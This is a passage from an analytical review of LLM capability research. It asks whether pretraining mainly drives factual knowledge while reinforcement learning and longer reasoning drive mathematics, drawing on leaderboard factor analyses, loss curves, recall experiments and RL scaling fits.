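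Among leading models, many of them closed, scores on GPQA Diamond rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not. The strong version of the account predicts this difference. But the sample is much smaller than the leaderboard, and the strongest models may score too close to the maximum on MATH for differences to show. The compute figures for closed models are also rough outside estimates.

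### Why mathematics improved and murder mysteries did not

Which of the six tests gained from post-training may depend on whether developers can train the skill against an automatic checker. Dividing the tests into knowledge and reasoning doesn't explain the pattern. Competition mathematics is the standard material for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a few lines of code can confirm that a text includes a certain keyword. On this view, *e*, the effect of reinforcement learning, is large for skills that models were trained on and small for the rest, which is consistent with Toby Ord's argument about narrow skills.

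This explanation is too broad as it stands, because programs mark all six tests. Some BBH tasks, such as multistep arithmetic and true-or-false logic, would be very easy to practise, and the algorithm that generates MuSR's problems could also generate practice material. The explanation works only if developers gave their models much more practice in mathematics and instruction-following than in these other tasks. That is plausible, but neither the leaderboard nor the study records what the models practised.

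Answer format separates the tests just as well. According to Hugging Face's description of its settings, only MATH and IFEval have no listed options. On the other four tests, the software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the options, so the model writes no working. A model that had learned to solve murder mysteries by writing two pages of reasoning would gain nothing from that skill on MuSR. These four tests therefore measure *U*, the score without written steps, while MATH measures *W*, the score with them. If this explains the scores, post-training improved only what a model can do in writing.

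If so, part of the two-input account could still hold, because BBH and MuSR would not be fair tests of reasoning trained by later compute. The evidence from MMLU-Pro would also be weaker. Hugging Face notes that more of its questions require reasoning than in the original MMLU, so its scores might also have risen if models could write out their working. The small gain on MMLU-Pro may therefore reflect the format as much as knowledge.

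Base models have a further disadvantage on the two written tests. Hugging Face accepts MATH answers only in a very specific format, and IFEval tests instruction following, which base models have not been trained to do. Some of the gain from post-training is therefore probably better presentation. Testing the same base models and their descendants on BBH, but letting them write out their answers, would help distinguish these explanations. Large gains from post-training would point to the test format, and small gains to a lack of practice.

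### One component that follows compute

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the six scores. The first three components accounted for about 95% of the variance. They fitted boundaries to each component as they had to each test. The boundary for the first component rose clearly with pretraining compute, while those for the second and third were almost flat.

This is good evidence that more pretraining raises many scores together, as both the general-ability view and the view that pretraining sets every level predict. If pretraining did much more for knowledge than for reasoning, we might expect one of the later components to separate the two and change with compute, but neither did.

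The analysis included only pretraining compute, so the flat components don't show that only one input matters. A component that followed post-training compute would also look flat when plotted against pretraining compute. The analysis also can't show whether knowledge gains anything from pretraining beyond its share of the general rise, because each component mixes all six tests.

### A general factor plus one for each test

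*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separated the part of the scores shared across tests from the part specific to each test. It used the same leaderboard as Zhang and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't independent, but it analysed 4,287 models' answers to individual questions, nearly 88 million answers in total.

Their preferred description is a bifactor model, which gives each AI model seven numbers. One is a general factor, *g*, which affects every question. The other six are specific factors, *s*, one for each test, which affect only that test's questions. The probability of a correct answer is

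1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*₀*g* + *a*₁*s* − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are how strongly it depends on the general factor and on the specific factor for its test.

On an MMLU-Pro question with *a*₀ = 1, *a*₁ = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, a model with *g* = 1 and an MMLU-Pro factor of 0, which is average, has a 62% chance of answering correctly. A model with the same *g* and an MMLU-Pro factor of 1 has a 79% chance. The two models have the same general ability, but the second does better on MMLU-Pro than expected from that ability, a difference that a single capability index cannot represent.

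Hardy and colleagues compared this bifactor model with five others, including one with a single general factor and one with six unrelated factors. Fitting all of the roughly 20,700 questions at once would have taken too much computation, so they repeatedly drew a small sample from each test and combined the results. They judged the models partly by how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting. In a typical sample, the bifactor model gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the model with a single general factor. The model with six unrelated factors reached 90%, but it doesn't explain why scores on different tests rise together.

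The specific factors are less distinct than their names suggest. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the tests and refitted the bifactor model, a standard fit index (where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. Much of the model's good fit therefore comes from its flexibility. In studies of people, bifactor models also tend to make the general factor look stronger than it is, and nobody has checked whether this happens with language models.

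### What a larger model gains

The analysis then related each factor to the model's parameter count and tuning, adjusting for differences between the accounts that submitted models. In this table, a slope is the change in a factor for each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Factor | Slope for size | Reliability | Effect of instruction tuning | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
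| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

The specific slopes add to the general one. Suppose a question depends equally on both factors, with *a*₀ and *a*₁ both 1, and a small model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With ten times the parameters, the model's log-odds rise by 1.05 + 0.52 = 1.57 if the question is from MMLU-Pro and by 1.05 + 0.13 = 1.18 if it is from MATH, which raises its chances to 83% and 76%. Knowledge gains more from size, as expected from the two-input account, but two-thirds of the MMLU-Pro gain in log-odds comes through the general factor.

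Reliability compares the size of a slope with how much it varied from one sample of questions to the next:

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope).

For the general factor, a reliability of 0.97 implies that the slope typically varied by about 0.2 around 1.05 between samples of questions. For MMLU-Pro, a reliability of 0.57 implies that it typically varied by about 0.45 around 0.52, so some samples would have shown almost no extra benefit from size. Reliability can be low even when the measurement is good. If size has no effect on a factor, the slope and its reliability will both be close to zero, however many questions the researchers use.

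Hardy and colleagues take the results as evidence that knowledge improves with scale beyond the general trend, while complex reasoning, measured by BBH and GPQA, does not. The conclusion about knowledge depends on one test. Hugging Face describes GPQA as a knowledge dataset, and under that label, one knowledge test would clearly improve beyond the general trend and the other would barely do so. GPQA tests both recall and reasoning, so neither label is wrong, but a theory about knowledge shouldn't depend on which one a researcher picks.

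The MMLU-Pro slope may not conflict with the flat second and third components in the other study. Each principal component combines all six tests, so an advantage on one test can show up in the first component instead of the second or third. The studies also measured scale differently, one by compute and the other by parameters.

If knowledge depends on how many facts a model can store, parameter count is a better measure than pretraining compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23. Zhang and colleagues would treat these models as nearly equal, while Hardy and colleagues would treat the second as almost nine times as large. The extra slope for MMLU-Pro is therefore evidence that knowledge follows model size, and only indirect evidence that it follows pretraining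 compute.

Raw test scores are a much less stable guide to the effect of model size than the general factor. Hardy and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.53 for the average slope of raw scores, this time measuring how much it varied between tests, model families, submitters and types of tuning. The typical variation was 94% as large as the slope, and differences between tests were the largest source. Plotting the average of the six scores against model size will therefore give a line that describes few of the tests well.

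### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning has an effect of 1.82 on the IFEval factor, the largest in the table and, with a reliability of 0.99, the most consistent. This is unsurprising, since instruction tuning is meant to make models follow instructions. Hardy and colleagues use a crude measure of instruction tuning, which is whether a model came with a chat template (the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation).

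They suggest that the drop of 1.03 on the MuSR factor may occur because training a model to follow instructions slightly impairs looser kinds of reasoning. The evidence for this trade-off is weak, because the reliability is 0.47 and, according to Hugging Face, few models do better than guessing on MuSR, so most have little ability to lose. The template might also affect how a model rates the listed options without changing how well it reasons.

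The regression has a separate coefficient for each type of model. These can be added to the template effect to compare a chat model entered with a template to a base model of the same size. The chat model is 1.84 higher on the IFEval factor, but 0.02 lower on the MATH factor and 0.08 lower on the general factor. By this estimate, ordinary chat tuning did not improve mathematics.

That appears to contradict the large gains on MATH in the other study, probably because Zhang and colleagues looked at the best 2% of models and at each base model's best descendant, while these coefficients describe typical models. Good post-training could improve mathematics performance a great deal, but most of the post-training on the leaderboard didn't. This is consistent with the two-input account, which concerns how much reinforcement learning a model had, because a label such as "chat" doesn't record that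 amount.

Differences between submitters also accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as differences between model families, presumably because some submitters had better data and methods. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of the average score, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one in the top 1% kept its place. The general factor is therefore useful for identifying strong models, but it doesn't reliably predict which will come first on a particular set of tests.

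### The missing reinforcement learning

The leaderboard closed in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1 and made large-scale reinforcement learning common among open models. Few entries had been trained this way. The newly tested models extend the period by a year, but their most common base models were small and often old, with 143 built on Mistral 7B and 124 on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Neither study measured any model's post-training compute, so neither can estimate *e*. They also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of fine-tuning on worked solutions. A Llama model fine-tuned on R1's answers would appear at the same point on the compute axis as one trained with weeks of reinforcement learning. Separating the two methods would require models that share one base and whose makers recorded both the post-training method and the number of operations.

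## What improves when pretraining stays the same

Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several models whose base models predict text almost equally well. Large differences in these models' scores must come mainly from later training or from how long the models reason before answering. Kaplan uses these models to argue against relying on pretraining loss alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports his figures, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives matching rounded figures. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds public scores from an Epoch AI list that runs to late 2025.

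| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 and by 10.5 points across the three Claude models, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A limit based only on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

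The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This difference in testing doesn't affect Kaplan's argument, which involves no comparison between the companies. The public index shows the same pattern, with an uncertainty range for GPT-4.5 that ends at 139.3, just below the start of o1's range.

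Loss still matters when post-training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher, though some of that may come from newer post-training. In 2026, the index has also tended to rise as loss falls. Across seven Anthropic models, ordered from a loss of 0.250 down to 0.225, AECI rises from 169.9 to 186.3, with only one drop along the way. But the gain for a given fall in loss varies. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with a fall in loss of 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 with a fall of 0.011.

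Equal losses don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Unlike Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the popular name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length before answering. On the public index, it scores about 136 when it answers directly and about 142 when it reasons first, so most of its lead over Claude 3.6 Sonnet depends on inference compute.

### Recall and mathematics in the same models

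A general index can't show which abilities rose. Suppose an index were the plain average of ten tests, eight of reasoning and two of recall. If each reasoning score rose by 20 points and recall didn't change, the average would rise by 16. A hospital looking only at the average couldn't tell that the model was no better at recalling drug interactions.

OpenAI's release documents for these models give separate scores for factual recall, on SimpleQA, and for mathematics, on the 2024 AIME.

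| Model | Pretraining loss | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 38% | 9% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 47% | 74% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 63% | 37% |

Mathematics scores rose by 65 points from GPT-4o to o1, while recall scores rose by 9. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining, scores 14 points higher than o3 on recall but 55 points lower on mathematics. The two-input account predicts both results.

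If a single ability explained the scores on SimpleQA and the AIME, and the log-odds on each test rose linearly with that ability, the two would rise in the same ratio whatever caused the improvement. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 1.02 on SimpleQA and 1.78 on the AIME, a ratio of less than 2. From GPT-4o to o1, they rose by 0.37 and 3.36, a ratio of about 9.

Four models and two tests are a small sample. OpenAI also chose SimpleQA's questions partly because GPT-4 got them wrong, which may have disadvantaged GPT-4o and the models built on it. The 9-point rise in recall from GPT-4o to o1, with no change in loss, is also a problem for the two-input account.

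### How reasoning helps a model recall

A higher score on a factual test shows better recall only if the model had no search tool. If it could search, the test measures how well it finds and reads a web page. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models with search disabled and reasoning either on or off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, and so the same stored facts, which means any difference in score comes from how well it retrieves them.

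On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right without reasoning and 27.9% with it. On EntityQuestions, whose questions are simple templates filled in with names, reasoning raised its score from 45.7% to 56.9%. Hardly any of these questions need to be broken into steps, and there was no sign that reasoning helped more on the few that do.

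Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, most of the way to the scores with real reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for computation even when they have no content. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and shrank beyond that.

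The facts a model recalls while reasoning also help it answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it had to answer directly. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues took recalled facts like these, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length.

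Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning that could be checked was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question. A hospital shouldn't assume that an answer is more reliable because the model listed related facts first.

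### Stored facts and missing ones

If reasoning helps only with retrieval, it should do little for facts that a model never stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the fact's original direction, such as where Oasis played their first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at that club.

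GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason. Thinking let models designed to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't stored.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storing and knowing. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of the two tasks with the passage, but as knowing it only if it succeeds on all four questions. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance of succeeding on each task or question, independently of the others, would appear to store 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). If reasoning raised each chance to 97%, it would appear to know 89%. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the hypothetical model is as likely to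 answer a question correctly as to complete a passage.

Real successes aren't independent, because a model that gets one question about a fact right will probably get the others right too. Some of the gap must also be genuine, since it is much larger for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

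Li, by contrast, found that thinking did not help on the most obscure questions. The two results are compatible if Li's hardest questions concern facts that most models never stored. A model can learn more easily from even a little-visited Wikipedia page than from a passing mention of a little-cited computer scientist.

A knowledge score therefore depends on two things:

knowledge score ≈ share of facts stored × share of stored facts retrieved.

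A model that has stored 60% of the answers and retrieves two-thirds of them scores 40%. Better retrieval could raise that to 60% but not much further. This would explain why o1 recalls more than GPT-4o but still much less than GPT-4.5. Under a revised two-input account, pretraining would set a limit on knowledge, and later compute would determine how close a model gets to it.

Small models often have little stored knowledge to retrieve. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions in Korean, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.8% with or without thinking, while thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score from 5.3% to 7.8%. Size doesn't explain everything, because EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, lost 1.1 points with thinking. HCX SEED gained 2.4 points, but its wrong answers also rose by 2.1 points because it declined fewer questions, which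 may not be an improvement for a hospital.

### Training a model to recall

The models in these comparisons had mostly practised reasoning on problems such as mathematics. Ma and Hewitt (2026) suspected in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that this had left the models poor at reasoning about facts. They added "think step-by-step" to questions for four reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, improved by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two factual tests. The addition didn't help on mathematics, probably because the models already reasoned as well as they could there.

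Practice on factual questions can help more directly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested whether such practice simply teaches facts. After reinforcement learning on rare facts, the model could produce common facts of other kinds that it couldn't produce before. The practice questions didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have stored them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning helps models recall stored knowledge. Its experiment made models answer at once, so longer answers can't explain the improvement.

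Reinforcement learning can raise recall when a developer trains for it. This contradicts the weak version of the two-input account, which says that reinforcement learning hardly matters for knowledge. But these models had already stored the facts, so the finding is consistent with the argument that pass-or-fail results are a poor way to teach new ones.

### How scores grow with reinforcement learning

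In the two-input account's equation for reasoning, every tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same amount. Shen and colleagues found this in chess, over the stretch before scores level off. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve that includes the levelling off. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the equation as

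score = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*).

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *r*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises.

Take a model that starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). With *B* = 1, its scores would be:

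| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% |

The first two tenfold increases add about 12 points each, as the simpler equation predicts, but the third adds only about 2. A developer who measured only the middle of the curve would greatly overestimate the gain from a larger run.

Across experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers and larger batches during training raised the performance ceiling but slowed the early gains. Model size mattered most. A large mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model. As in chess, a stronger starting model made reinforcement learning more productive.

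Khatri and colleagues fitted the curves to performance on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so the curves describe how a model improves on the kind of problem it trains on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to other benchmarks. It proves that, in a simplified setting with one training problem, benchmark scores approximately follow the same kind of curve if the benchmark's questions overlap with that problem. The proof also allows the fitted ceiling to differ from the score the model would eventually reach, so a flat curve doesn't show that a model can't improve.

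### Better training or longer answers?

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of long answers, which makes the effects of training and inference compute hard to separate. Toby Ord tried to separate them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built it from Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of its answer length and drew a line through them. He counted the distance from the older model's score up to that line as the gain from training, since answer length is equal at both points, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

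| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |

Longer answers helped least on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most knowledge of the three benchmarks. On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. If every tenfold increase in length adds the same number of points, each adds about 19, so the 6 points from training equal the gain from roughly doubling answer length.

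Ord has also estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute yields roughly half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would then take ten thousand times as much reinforcement-learning compute. The estimate comes from the middle of the curves, and the ratio could be quite different near a performance ceiling.

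Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited training and longer output about equally for the improvement. They measured the effect of training by comparing the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote about twice as much, so their figure for training includes some benefit from length, which Ord's method corrects for.

A reader who replied to Ord agreed that reinforcement learning works mostly through longer answers, but disputed his premise that the growth of pretraining had stalled. The reader thought GPT-4.5 disappointed people because it used closer to ten times GPT-4's compute than a hundred times, and that reinforcement learning would turn out to be the one-off boost. Ord answered that returns to pretraining may well follow the old curve, but companies were scaling it up more slowly and getting less practical benefit from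 it. OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, which supports the reader's expectation that pretraining would recover. This doesn't settle the argument, because Ord was talking about adding chips, and some of the fall may come from better methods.

Dividing the credit for the 28-point gain on MATH between the training and the extra tokens is also somewhat artificial, because the gain needed both. Claude 3.6 Sonnet would probably have gained little from writing 30 times as much, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet loses most of its advantage when it can't write that much.

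Larger models don't seem to need fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. One task was to add up a list of *n* numbers. The chance of a correct total fell roughly as

e^(−*n*/*ν*),

where *ν* is a length that measures the model's capability. It was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. On a list of 100 numbers, the formula gives them success rates of about 2% and 76%.

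Capability grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.69, so doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long. Correct answers took more tokens for longer lists, but large and small models used similar numbers of tokens on the same list. Addition requires no rare facts and all five models had the same kind of post-training, so the effect of size is further evidence against the strong version of the two-input account. However, the base models come from two families, Qwen and Llama, which may explain some of the difference.

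### The speed-up around reasoning models

If post-training and inference compute raise only some abilities, progress on those abilities should have sped up more than on others when developers began investing in that compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that models can complete, a combined mathematics index, and an index of WeirdML V2's machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well they predicted later ones.

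Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted scores best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. A single straight line predicted scores best on WeirdML V2, with no sign that progress had sped up.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 didn't show the same speedup because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This pattern fits the idea that reinforcement learning improves the particular skills developers train. If it improved one general ability, progress on WeirdML V2 should have sped up too. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before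 reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone unnoticed. None of the four measures tests recall separately from other abilities.

Epoch AI also warns that developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and inference compute grew, all within a few months. The trend alone isn't enough to tell which of these changes mattered. It is also uncertain when the trend changed. In one Epoch AI analysis, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. Another analysis, from Epoch AI's list of scores, puts the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

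A late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the speed-up of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. Many people attribute that later change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it was simply large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

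Kaplan's figures make that explanation plausible but incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 AECI points at constant loss by February 2025, so Anthropic had some success with reasoning training well before its trend changed. In 2026, its pretraining loss also began to fall faster. Anthropic hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it used for each Claude model, so we can't tell how much of the later speed-up came from reasoning training and how much from pretraining.

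## Whether statistical dimensions can be matched to training inputs

Developers seldom publish how much reinforcement learning a model had, and the amount is hard to infer from scores. Even if scores varied along two dimensions, many different pairs of dimensions would fit the same scores, so the fit alone would not show that one dimension reflects pretraining and the other later training.

### Two descriptions of the same scores

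Suppose four models take tests of trivia, mathematics and science. A model's trivia score is 10 times its knowledge, its mathematics score is 10 times its reasoning, and its science score is 5 times its knowledge plus 5 times its reasoning.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Trivia | Mathematics | Science | Level | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 4 | −2 |
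| C | 2 | 6 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 | 0 |

The last two columns describe the same models in another way. "Level" is the average of knowledge and reasoning, and "lean" is half of reasoning minus knowledge. With these two factors,

trivia = 10 × (level − lean)

mathematics = 10 × (level + lean)

science = 10 × level.

Both descriptions reproduce every score exactly, and testing more models wouldn't help choose between them, because they are algebraically equivalent. On a graph with knowledge and reasoning as its axes, the second description turns the axes by 45 degrees and changes their units. Statisticians call the turn a rotation, and any other angle would fit the scores equally well.

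Analysts usually pick the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, then name each factor after the tests that depend on it most. Here this rule favours knowledge and reasoning, because two of the three tests then each depend on only one factor. If most of the tests were mixed ones like science, it would favour level and lean. *Sloth* (2024), which models how skills grow within families of language models, fits its skills without constraints and then rotates them to make them easier to interpret. A rotation chosen for that reason isn't evidence about training.

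Even with full records of the inputs, an analyst couldn't determine which factors are real. Suppose a unit of pretraining adds 1 to both knowledge and reasoning, while a unit of reinforcement learning adds 1 to reasoning only. The analyst could take knowledge as one factor and reasoning minus knowledge as the other. The first would then depend only on pretraining and the second only on reinforcement learning, even though pretraining improves both abilities. Whenever two inputs affect two factors in different proportions, the analyst can choose axes so that each factor depends on only one input. The two-input account is a claim about recall tests and reasoning tests, so the evidence for it has to come from scores on those tests.

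The number of dimensions can also differ from the number of inputs. Two inputs that raise all scores in the same proportions produce one dimension, and a single ability can produce two dimensions. Suppose three models score 50%, 90% and 95% on an easy test and 5%, 10% and 50% on a hard one. A single ability could explain these scores, since the models come in the same order on both tests. But plotting one test's scores against the other's gives three points that don't lie on a straight line, so principal component analysis needs a second component to describe them fully.

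### Three factors, one factor or four

Early studies disagreed about the number of dimensions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Using a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, they selected three factors, which accounted for 82% of the variance. They named these comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning, but acknowledged that such names are somewhat subjective.

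None of the three factors is a knowledge factor. WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, depended mostly on the comprehension factor, as did tests of summarising news articles. TruthfulQA, which Burnell had labelled a test of knowledge, depended on the reasoning factor.

All three factors rose with model size, comprehension most clearly. Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This looks like a partial match between reasoning and post-training, but two models account for more than three-quarters of the variation in the reasoning factor. Both are versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Each had 175 billion parameters, and Burnell and colleagues suggest that their scores may reflect the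 combination of size and tuning.

Ilić and Gignac, whose 2024 study Krakauer summarises, found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They compared it to the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, and found little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the three factors in the earlier one correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, and a general factor common to all three could explain those correlations.

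That general factor may largely reflect model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that ordinary factor analysis often produces a factor that tracks parameter count, because size affects scores so strongly. Kearns's alternative lets size affect several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, and allows for measurement error. Applied to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor and fitted better on measures that penalise complexity. The bifactor study of the same leaderboard also found that the general factor rose much more with size than any test-specific factor did. This is the closest match yet between a statistical dimension and a training input, but it involves only the general factor and links it to parameter count rather than to a type of compute.

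Krakauer's study, from April 2026, covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the possible scores missing. To decide how many components were real, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times and kept a component only if it was larger than 95% of its counterparts in the shuffled data. The first component passed this test in all seven analyses, and the second passed in none.

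Krakauer nevertheless describes a structure beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA still correlated positively with each other, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. Most other correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. But removing the first component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. When all *k* tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below it on others. The average correlation should be about −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five tests, and Krakauer found −0.24. MATH and GPQA are also harder than GSM8K and HumanEval, so the two pairs may come from one ability with curved effects, as in the example of the easy and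 hard tests.

Krakauer had no data on training compute, so he compared models by release period instead. Among models released from September 2024 onward, a second component seemed to separate depth of search from breadth of recall, which resembles the two-input account. However, this group contains only four models, too few for the shuffling test, and Krakauer places GSM8K and HumanEval on the recall side. Both test multi-step problems whose answers a program can check, so under the two-input account they would belong with search.

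A four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI, also from 2026 and separate from Epoch AI's own index, treats both people and AI models as test-takers. It predicts each benchmark score by passing a weighted sum of four abilities through an S-shaped curve. The data cover only 6% of the possible scores, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit them equally well. Repeated runs at first produced two different sets of axes, and they still disagreed after the developers assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything. The runs agreed only after the developers also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even with both assumptions.

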